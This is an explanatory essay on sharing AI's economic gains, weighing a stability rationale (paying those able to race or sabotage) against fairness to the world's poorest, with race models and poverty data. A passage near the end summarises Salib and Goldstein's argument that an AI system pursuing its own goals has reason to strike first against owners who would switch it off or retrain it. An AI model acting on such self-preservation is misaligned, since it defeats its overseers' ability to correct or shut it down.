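# Sharing AI's gains with those able to threaten or with those in need

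## What AI benefit sharing is and why the reason for it matters

AI benefit sharing means efforts to give people or states access to the economic and other gains of artificial intelligence, beyond what markets would bring them. Interest in it has grown because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and because some economists think such systems could replace much human labour, so that the income goes to the systems' owners. Proposals range from free subscriptions and donated computing time to a global fund that would pay out part of AI companies' profits.

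People favour sharing for two different reasons. The stability rationale is that sharing helps keep the peace, because actors able to race, sabotage or rebel will have less reason to do so if they stand to gain from the existing arrangement. The fairness rationale is that people, above all the worst off, have moral claims to the gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend a broad version of the fairness rationale, on which everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. A donor can hold both views without noticing the difference while the sums are small, but it matters when the gains are large and more for one claimant means less for another.

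The gains are already large and concentrated in few places. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, based on the value that OpenAI's *Our structure* gives for a 26% stake. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 2% of its data-centre capacity, according to UNA Boulder's *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*. The capacity figure comes second-hand from a local United Nations association, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day and that two billion people have no internet access, so they cannot use even a free chatbot.

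### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of benefit that a donor can share, each from a different stage of production: the resources used to make AI (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to the finished systems, and the money the systems earn. The report deals with sharing between countries, but the same categories work within a single country.

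A scheme for African start-ups is an example of sharing resources. In February 2026 the governments of Italy and Kenya and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced 1.5 million hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The hours are for 130 innovators working on climate resilience, food security and voice systems in local languages, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 11,500 hours each, or one chip running continuously for sixteen months. A small company can do useful work with that, such as adapting an existing speech model to a language that the large developers neglect, but it could not come close to building a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world.

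Malta is an example of shared access. Under a deal that OpenAI (2026) announced in May, Maltese citizens who complete a course on using AI get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. OpenAI does not state who pays. If the Maltese government buys the subscriptions, it is subsidising its own citizens; if OpenAI gives them away, the deal is also a cheap way to win customers. Malta is also a rich country. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year's subscription at the January 2025 price of $20 a month would have cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in the world's low-income countries.

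The largest current example of sharing money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation has instead held ordinary shares. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI, and it has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors hold the other 47%. Holding shares does not itself distribute any money. OpenAI expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over a year in curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, resilience to AI's risks, and community programmes. That $1 billion is under 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring.

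Under this definition, benefit sharing must go "beyond what markets would bring." A price cut that a company would have made anyway helps its customers but isn't benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that sharing schemes will prove redundant, since people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models and the price of using paid ones keeps falling. Nobody can observe what the market would have done, so schemes like Malta's are borderline cases.

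Sharing benefits also differs from sharing power. Benefit sharing in the narrow sense leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power sharing changes it markedly. A leading state shares benefits if it sends another country money, medicines or monitored access to an AI model that it can switch off at will. It shares power if it hands over offensive weapons, a veto over how the leading state uses its own most advanced systems, or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which the recipient can then copy and run without permission). The boundary is blurry, since a very large payment that the giver can never take back also gives the recipient power.

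The distinction matters most when the giver wants a large sacrifice in return. A state asked to shut down its advanced AI programme may reasonably doubt that cash or revocable access is enough, because once it has stopped, the giver could break the deal and keep all the gains. The state may hold out for something the giver cannot take back. A village clinic that wants a diagnostic tool has little or no such worry.

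### The motives behind existing proposals

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing into inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination, and geopolitics. Inclusive growth covers the worry that the gains will go to rich countries before, or instead of, poor ones, and the worry that they will go to owners of capital at the expense of workers whose jobs AI takes over. Most of what people say about fairness belongs in this first group.

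Dennis and colleagues define self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside influence. If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI, the supplier may ask for political favours, much as states that control oil or financial infrastructure do now. Ending this dependence is expensive. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, note that governments across the Global South are trying to build their own AI foundations while entry costs remain high. Gifts do not always reduce dependence, and some increase it, for instance when the donor requires the recipient to use only the donor's cloud services, or withdraws the gift once the recipient relies on it.

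It would be natural to file the stability rationale under geopolitics and stop there, but the geopolitical heading is much wider than that. It takes in four aims:

- rewarding countries that adopt international safety standards;
- making it less costly to lose an AI race, so that fewer states run risks to win it;
- spreading defensive tools, such as systems that detect cyberattacks or new pandemics, which protect the giver as well;
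- winning allies and markets.

The plainest stability rationale for sharing AI's benefits is that it makes losing the AI race less damaging. Dennis and colleagues apply the same idea when they suggest, in discussing partnerships, that a United States far ahead in AI might share something with its competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests will survive. Sharing benefits in return for safety standards can also serve stability, if the country that adopts them would otherwise have built something dangerous.

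Much of what governments do at present is meant to win allies and markets, which is a different motive from responding to threats or need. The United States runs an American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. In the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt ties American leadership in AI to the ability to export it to allies, and says he wants the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". By July the young programme had received 78 applications from industry groups. That was more than officials said they had expected but, as GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes, far fewer than former Commerce officials had expected.

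China is courting some of the same countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). No Western country joined. President Xi Jinping also promised the Global South 5,000 AI training places over five years, as The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* reports.

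When either government sells chips to a friendly country or trains its engineers, it is competing for customers and for votes in international bodies, not buying off a threat. So evidence that great powers see a strategic use in sharing AI does not by itself show that they accept the stability rationale. Conversely, some concern for stability appears under inclusive growth. Dennis and colleagues warn that mass unemployment could bring political polarisation and a backlash against AI, and suggest support for displaced workers as one answer. The same support follows the stability rationale if it is given to prevent the backlash, and the fairness rationale if it is given because the workers have lost their living.

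### Leverage, and two ways of using it

The stability rationale focuses on claimants with leverage, meaning those who can make others worse off by refusing to cooperate. Leverage differs from the threat payoff, which is what a claimant could secure *for itself* by refusing. For example, an engineer who could leak a company's most valuable model has a great deal of leverage, but a very poor threat payoff if the leak would lead to prison. A state that could build its own frontier AI has both leverage and a good threat payoff.

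Leverage comes in two kinds, withholding and harming. An actor that withholds keeps back something of its own, such as labour, goods or consent, and leaves others roughly where they would have been without it. An actor that harms makes them worse off than that. The United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to help enforce its restrictions on AI chips, and any of them could withhold that help. A state could also harm a rival by sabotaging its data centres. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and the chip designer Nvidia each control what Dennis and colleagues call a chokepoint in the supply chain, and could refuse to sell. A developer could also threaten to do harm by publishing a model it knew to be dangerous.

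Workers can strike, or they can wreck the equipment replacing them. Insiders, the researchers and engineers at AI companies, can resign and take their skills elsewhere, or they can steal the model weights or plant a hidden flaw in the system.

Some important cases are hard to sort this way. A country that has built its economy on imported chips will experience a sudden embargo as harm, whatever the exporter calls it. Racing is even harder to sort. A state that presses on with its own AI programme is withholding a promise of restraint, and states do not ordinarily need permission to develop technology. But if it skips safety work in its haste, it puts everyone else in danger.

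### Two claimants

Two countries might claim a share of the gains from AI. One is a rival state that is fairly prosperous and has its own frontier AI programme, some way behind the leader's. The other is a poor country with no AI industry, no place in the chip supply chain and no means of disrupting anybody, and it could not easily buy such means. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments there little room for costly AI industrial policy.

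Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI development under an agreement yields gains of 100, all of which go to the leader unless it shares them. If the rival refuses to cooperate and races, the leader ends up with 55 and the rival with 20, while the remaining 25 is lost to duplicated effort, accidents and sabotage. The rival's threat payoff is 20, so it will not accept less than that. The leader would lose 45 in a race, so it would do better to give the rival anything up to 45 to avoid one. If the poor country refuses to cooperate, the leader still has 100 and the poor country still has nothing. The poor country's threat payoff is therefore zero, and a purely self-interested leader would give it nothing in return for its goodwill.

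Someone who shares for stability therefore gives to the rival first, somewhere between 20 and 45, and has no reason to give the poor country anything. Someone who shares for fairness would instead start with the poor country, where the same sum relieves far more hardship, and give to the prosperous rival last, if at all. The numbers don't show which of them is right.

Real claimants are more mixed. A large rival may have many poor citizens, and a poor country may own a mineral that chipmakers need. But the two rankings also respond to different events. If the rival dismantled its programme for good, the stability reason for paying it would disappear, but its people's claim in fairness would not change. If the poor country acquired the means to shut down a few data centres, it would rank higher on stability grounds without having become any poorer.

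## The case for sharing with those able to race, sabotage or rebel

The poor country in that example has its own reasons to want the leader to pay the rival first. If their race ended in a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could switch off, its people would suffer along with everyone else, and they would have fewer doctors and smaller food reserves. They have no say in whether the race takes place, and the few companies and governments that do would each give up something valuable by holding back. At its strongest, the stability rationale is that AI's gains should first be used to make restraint worthwhile for those who could cause a catastrophe, because every other use of the gains depends on avoiding one.

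A person who cared only about the worst off could accept sharing AI's gains with those able to race, sabotage or rebel. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Lowering its probability by one percentage point would then save 80 million lives on average, most of them outside the rich countries. Even a very wasteful payment to a prosperous rival could be the best thing to do for the poor if it lowered the risk by that much.

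The case for paying racers to hold back works only if the payment changes what they do and there is no cheaper way to get the same restraint, such as passing a law.

### Taking the prize out of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs racing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable, and a lab that uses more reaches the end sooner. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize, Π, worth three times B. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

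Delay makes the labs safer in this model because safety research carries on in the meantime. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) when all the labs arrive a month later. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

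Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of labs, here three;
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%, which is what a lab loses by getting its money a month later;
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps in winning the prize. At the value used, 0.075, a head start of one month improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a head start of a year multiplies them by 2.5;
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). With these numbers that is 3B out of 6B, or one half. It has nothing to do with circles.

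In the formula, a lab that waits a month loses 0.25% to discounting and another 2.5% to worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. But a lab that waits alone removes only its own third of the danger, so a month has to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the lab gains by waiting.

Of the same total, 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from the lab's ignoring the two-thirds of the benefit of its caution that goes to competitors, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a common rule slowed all three labs, none would lose ground, and a month would need to be worth only 0.25% to justify the wait. The racing labs pass up a month's delay that would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

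The table gives the results, including two cases in which the labs share the prize.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Winner takes half, labs split the other half equally | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Labs split the whole prize equally | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
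| A common rule sets every lab's pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan does not discuss splitting the prize. The 12% comes from a case in which a lottery awards it regardless of who arrives first. An equal split gives each lab the same expected payoff as the lottery, B plus a third of Π, so labs in the model would behave the same way. Splitting half the prize leaves only a quarter of the labs' total value to compete for, and Gan's results include that case too. Sharing the first half of the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points and sharing the second half lowers it by another 37, so sharing only half achieves somewhat less than half of the total reduction.

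The labs would gain from an equal split. On Gan's figures, each lab's expected payoff more than triples, because its chance of surviving to collect anything rises from 25% to 88%, which far outweighs the longer wait. An equal split also needs less policing than a common rule, under which a lab could still improve its chance of the prize by secretly speeding up. Once the labs have irrevocably pooled the prize, none has that incentive, so nobody needs to monitor how they use their computers.

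For this to work, nobody outside the race needs to receive anything, and the model does not strictly require paying the racers either. If a government taxed the whole prize away and gave it to the poor, the labs would slow down just as much, because they respond to what speed earns them, not to who gets the rest of the money. The reason to pay racers is to get their agreement when nobody can compel it. A government can compel labs within its own country, and it could impose the common rule, which works even better than payment. The case for payment is therefore stronger between states.

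Asking labs to hold back voluntarily achieves much less. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two competitors slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Even if the labs spent a quarter of their computing power on safety, five times the model's usual assumption, the chance of catastrophe in a race would still be 54%, partly because the labs would use the extra safety to race faster.

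These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 75% is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. With an input of 25%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. The prize also matters less if labs already bear the full cost of the danger they create, for instance through strict liability. The chance of catastrophe in a race is then 33%, so there is less risk for sharing to reduce.

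If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, the prize doesn't explain why labs race. They would race at least as fast without it, because they want their money sooner and bear only part of the risk. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, though the comparison is loose because the surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff. Still, the model gives little support for sharing the prize if racing is only moderately dangerous.

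Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find something similar in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for both states to prefer pausing. Sharing the gains is one way to reduce that advantage. However, they also find that racing is hardest to prevent when the two states are almost level, because each then has a good chance of winning with a final sprint.

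### Which laggards get a deal

No court can force a leading state to share its gains from AI, so it will share them only if it wants to. In the working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when it would. In their model, two states do AI research in a series of rounds. Research costs money, and any round may produce a useful discovery, an accident that hurts both states, or both. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. That discovery ends the race, bringing a lasting reward to the state that makes it first and a lasting penalty to the other.

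In the deal they study, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so that the gap between the two stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets a stream of useful technology without paying for research, and the leader becomes certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting, and the leader shares only what it has already tried out.

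Whether both sides accept depends on the size of the gap between them. In one numerical example from Stafford and Trager, both accept when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to risk a race. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

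In this model, higher stakes make agreement possible, though one might expect them to make it harder. In the example, the penalty for losing is four times the reward for winning. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty to equal the reward and changed nothing else, no gap between the leader and the laggard produced a deal. The laggard was now always willing, but the leader had too little to lose from a race to share.

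The Goldilocks effect requires high stakes, fairly frequent discoveries, and a low chance that any single discovery will be transformative. The everyday payoff from discoveries must also fall in a middle range. If it is too low, a distant laggard drops out on its own and the leader need not offer anything. If it is too high, there is no gap at which both states would stop racing.

However, when accidents would do enough damage, the leader will share with a laggard no matter how far behind it is, just to stop it from experimenting. A state with no hope of winning can still endanger everyone, and the leader has a reason to share with it for as long as it does.

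Money would be simpler to hand over than technology, but a promise to keep paying the laggard not to race can fail. While the laggard sits out, the leader goes on making discoveries and the gap widens. A race harms the leader less as its lead grows, so the most it would pay to avoid one keeps falling, and reaches zero once the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing again just before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that and would stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the first round, so the two never make a deal. Paying everything in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and carry on racing.

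Shared technology avoids both problems. The gap between leader and laggard never widens, so the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing. The leader knows this, which gives it a continuing reason to keep its word.

Cash deals sometimes work. Stafford and Trager find that they break down when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the leader would keep paying long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases cash is the only kind of deal both sides would accept. They also find that technology deals can hold even if the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing research in secret. The laggard may have no reason to cheat when accidents are likely or very harmful, or when transformative AI is far off.

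Proponents cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but other countries objected to giving up the option of building them without getting something in return. Ten years before the treaty, American intelligence had judged several of these countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text promised every party a share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would both inspect and help the recipients. Of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons, nine have done so.

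This fits the model fairly well, since the superpowers made concessions while several states were close to a bomb but not too close. It is weaker evidence that technology sharing kept those states from building one, because many of them also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Dane Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade, and some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that the recipient seeks weapons. The treaty also gave the same rights to countries that could never have built a bomb, though a leader that made concessions only to secure restraint would have had no reason to include them.

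A different kind of model suggests that poor countries are less likely to receive technology because they are usually far behind. Yotov and colleagues (2025) model a developed and a developing country that each divide their resources between arms and production. The developed country is more likely to block a technology transfer when the technological gap is larger.

### What a leader could offer

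Suppose the United States is the leader. It might want China to halt its riskiest AI development and promise not to steal American model weights. In return, it could give China purely defensive AI tools, which would make China safer without making it much better at attacking. It could offer Taiwan military protection and money in exchange for chips and help with the chip restrictions. It might ask other allies to stop weaponised AI from spreading, and give them supervised use of models it does not release publicly.

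The Marshall Plan is a precedent for this kind of generosity. Through it, the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The aid strengthened American alliances, created customers for American goods, and steadied a region that might otherwise have produced another war.

The leader can adjust access to AI more finely than most gifts. It can offer a model one to three generations old, restrict it to medicine or logistics, slow it down, or record every use. It can also rent out computing power good enough to run models but not to train them. The leader can revoke most of this access, so it is unlikely to satisfy a state that must give up a great deal for it. Access also shares a weakness with cash in Stafford and Trager's model, because the recipient learns little about how to build such systems and so the gap keeps widening.

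Other offers have less to do with technology. The leader could let foreign governments add their own tests to the ones its models must pass, bring foreign scientists into its safety research, or give regular briefings on its progress. It could extend its nuclear umbrella or promise not to build certain offensive systems. Giving foreign governments a seat with a real vote would go further, because it would mean sharing power.

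Any offer has to be credible to the recipient. The two sides could move in small steps that either can reverse. China, for instance, could halt its programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States broke its word. This would preserve its threat, much as sharing technology does. Each side could also deposit a large sum with a third party, to be forfeited to the other side if it cheated.

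None of these devices would bind a leader whose AI had made it immune to retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. A rival that expected this might refuse any deal, or even attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Any agreement on sharing should therefore come before anyone has such a lead, even though generous offers at that stage may strengthen a rival or tempt other states to start their own programmes.

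### Revolt and backlash at home

Within a country, the people most likely to make trouble are those whose work AI takes over. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Meanwhile, AI and chip companies might be worth about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes might reach well into the trillions. His main remedy is progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular.

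Amodei first justifies this tax on moral grounds. He then makes what he calls a pragmatic argument to the world's billionaires: if they do not support a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

Much of what Amodei warns about in the essay is lawful. He describes a public backlash that is already brewing and says it might produce, for example, bans on data centres and badly designed wealth taxes. But he also raises the possibility of civil unrest, and worries that societies would then have to deal with AI's other dangers amid public anger. This connects the domestic argument with the one about catastrophe, because a government facing riots over jobs is in a poor position to negotiate a treaty with a rival or supervise its own AI companies.

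Amodei gives no evidence about how likely unrest is or how much money would prevent it. He heads a company that would pay the tax, so he has no obvious private advantage in arguing for it, although a company that expects to be taxed eventually has good reason to want to help design the tax.

The argument also gives more reason to compensate some of the people who lose out than others. The essay's examples of threatened work include entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law. Graduates who lose such jobs vote in the countries where the AI companies are based, and many live near the people whose wealth is at stake. A farm labourer in Malawi may lose more from AI, or gain less, but cannot vote for an American wealth tax or blockade a data centre in Virginia, so someone who wanted only to prevent a backlash would compensate the graduates first.

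Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, extend the idea to AI systems that might rebel. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who finds it pursuing its own goals will switch it off or retrain it, so a system able to plan ahead has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to strike before it does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. A bare right not to be switched off would help little, since humans could revoke it later and it benefits the AI only at their expense. Salib and Goldstein would instead let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI system could then supply a cancer cure in return for computing time to use as it liked, and over the years such trades would be worth more to each side than victory. The system would also have something to lose if a court punished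 it. This works only while humans have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think they will for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything, because its time will be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. Amodei is more doubtful, because if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even the slight effort of dealing with them could make trade pointless.

### Those who pose no threat

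Anyone who cannot race, sabotage or rebel receives no share of AI's gains under the stability rationale. Gan's calculation of the best common pace counts only the labs' gains and losses, and leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt. Salib and Goldstein leave aside AI systems that humans can reliably control, which they call "too weak to care much about", because their subject is the risk of conflict and such systems cannot start one.

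People without leverage still benefit from the peace that others are paid to keep. If racing is as dangerous as Gan's main case supposes, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12% is worth more to a poor family than any sum it could plausibly receive. But the takeoff period also lasts three years longer, so the family waits longer for whatever medicines and cheaper goods the AI would have brought, and nobody needs its consent to the delay. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a deal which suits both competitors may not suit third parties. For some technologies, the delay could harm outsiders more than the added safety helps them, while for the most dangerous ones, outsiders might prefer a complete ban to any deal.

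People who have leverage now may also lose it. Amodei observes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and fears that ordinary citizens will lose their influence if AI does the work instead. People without jobs can't exert pressure by striking. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader stops paying a laggard once the laggard can no longer catch up. A government or company that supported displaced workers only to keep the peace would have the same reason to stop once those workers could no longer disturb it.

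## The case for sharing with the worst off

People who cannot threaten anyone can still have a fair claim to a technology's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open their case with the example of obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed forceps in the early 1600s. They could save mother and child in a difficult birth, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar design in 1723, and within a decade forceps were entering standard practice. The women who died in the meantime had no leverage over the Chamberlens, so the stability rationale would have given the family no reason to help them.

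Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that change many parts of life and create enormous value, as electricity did and AI may. The benefit has to be something a person can use, so the chance to buy a chatbot subscription doesn't count for someone without electricity. Inventors and investors may still earn more than others. The claim rules out only the view that those who build a technology may keep all of its benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share.

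### Five grounds for the claim

One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments starts from human rights. People have rights to adequate food, health care, schooling and shelter, and those who lack these things have a claim to other people's help. If a technology is the only way to provide them, or the best practical way, the claim extends to that technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that, for most uses, AI is not yet the only way.

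They answer the objection that human rights bind governments, not AI companies, by arguing that when a government cannot or will not act, the duty passes to whoever can. They also accept that this claim to a share of AI's gains ends once everyone has the essentials, although the list of essentials grows. If AI makes a higher standard of health care easy to provide, people may come to have a right to it.

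The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good to others, has no such upper limit. Its premise is that if you can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. AI developers who could spread the benefits widely with little sacrifice therefore ought to do so. This premise is much weaker than the consequentialist view that everyone must always do whatever has the best results, which many philosophers find too demanding.

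But frontier AI is expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be compared with the good that sharing would do, and that it is small by that measure. They admit that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. A better answer may be that once a model is built, letting one more person use it costs little. Still, a company that expected to give its models away might never have built them.

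A third reason is luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, luckier people have a responsibility to even things out, and technology is a powerful way to do so.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and others doubt that bad luck creates duties for people who did not cause it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly keep their position, replying that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life. They also consider why the lucky should share technology rather than just send money. They answer that rich countries send far less money than is needed, and that access to earlier technologies did much to determine which countries prospered.

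The next argument is that anyone who draws on shared knowledge should give something back. AI developers depend on what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge, which includes the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded research, and the writing on which companies train their models. People who support AI development today, such as miners, teachers and those who keep the power grid running, should also get more than their wages in return.

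Nozick argued that people owe nothing for benefits they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is harder to show that *everyone* contributed. They answer that nobody can trace all the contributions, so the practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. That works for a farmer whose taxes helped pay for a university. But a two-year-old on a remote island has plainly contributed nothing, so the child's claim must rest on something else, such as the idea that humanity owns the earth's resources in common.

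Their last argument is about the world economy. Principles of justice apply within a state partly because its members cooperate, live under rules it enforces, and cannot easily escape their effects. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the world economy now has the same features and falls far short of even modest standards of justice. About 650 million people are hungry. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of those in poor ones, and whoever rules a country can sell its oil and minerals and keep the proceeds.

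Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that wealthy governments may bear the main duty to repair the damage. But AI companies also profit from these supply chains, and when governments do nothing, part of the responsibility falls to others with the power to help.

### Who comes first

The five arguments favour different people. The argument from human rights favours the poorest, wherever they live, and gives no reason to share with anyone who already has the essentials. The argument from luck favours people born in poor countries, even after they have escaped destitution. The argument from beneficence favours spending money where it does the most good, which is usually among the poor, but perhaps not among those who are very expensive to reach.

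The tree of knowledge argument supports a payment to everybody, including a retired teacher in Ohio and the citizens of the prosperous rival in the earlier example. It could even favour the rich, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that people who contributed more may deserve larger returns. Much of the research behind modern AI comes from universities and companies in wealthy countries, so a fund that paid strictly by contribution would send a good deal of its money there.

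The argument from background injustice favours sharing with those who suffered it, and they are not always the poorest. Suppose that two countries are equally poor, one because its rulers stole the oil revenue for forty years with the help of foreign buyers, and the other because it has poor soil and little rain. Their people have equal claims based on need, but the people of the first country have a stronger claim based on injustice, and they might keep it even if they became somewhat richer than the people of the second.

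Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take the agreement between their arguments as a sign of strength. The agreement does support the conclusion that everyone has some claim, but it helps much less in deciding how large each person's share should be, which they leave open.

### Need and access in 2026

The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, 10.1% of the world's population, lived on less than $3 a day in 2024, and projects that the share will fall to 9.8% in 2026. The UNDP's broader poverty index covers hardships such as hunger, missed schooling and a lack of clean water or electricity. The number of people it counts as poor rose to 1.2 billion this year, the first increase since the index was created in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026). Population growth explains part of the rise, and 33 countries reduced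 their poverty rates.

Extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in Africa. Our World in Data, using World Bank figures, puts the rate at 43% in sub-Saharan Africa and under 2% in South Asia. But more than 80% of South Asians live on $3 to $10 a day. Worldwide, 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, the poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, according to the latest World Bank poverty study, as reported in Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026). Most people who have left extreme poverty since 2000 still live below that line, and an illness or a bad harvest could push them back into extreme poverty.

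Growth has done little for those still in extreme poverty. In the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, Baah and Lakner calculate that average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026, to $22 a day. Among the extreme poor it rose by only 10%, to $1.95. The comparison understates how much growth helped the poor, because the hundreds of millions of people who rose above $3 a day are no longer counted among the extreme poor.

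These figures also give a rough cost for ending extreme poverty. About 811 million people are, on average, $1.05 a day below the line, which comes to about $310 billion a year. Delivering the money would add to that, as would payments that reached the wrong people. But the estimate is in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, and money goes further in poor countries, so the cost at market exchange rates would be lower.

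Access to AI is also unequal, partly because two billion people have no internet connection. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises developing countries against trying to build their own all-purpose frontier models. It recommends what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone, even where electricity and internet access are scarce. Examples include weather forecasts for farmers and help with medical screening.

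The people most likely to lose their work to AI are generally not those in greatest need. Jobs in rich countries are over three times as likely to be at risk of automation by generative AI as jobs in poorer countries, according to Roy in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. A fund that compensated people for lost jobs would therefore pay out mainly in rich countries. For someone living on $2 a day, the more immediate danger is that AI changes nothing, not that it takes their job.

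### Turning the claim into shares

Several rules put the worst off first, and they differ most in how they treat people in the middle. The best known is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*.

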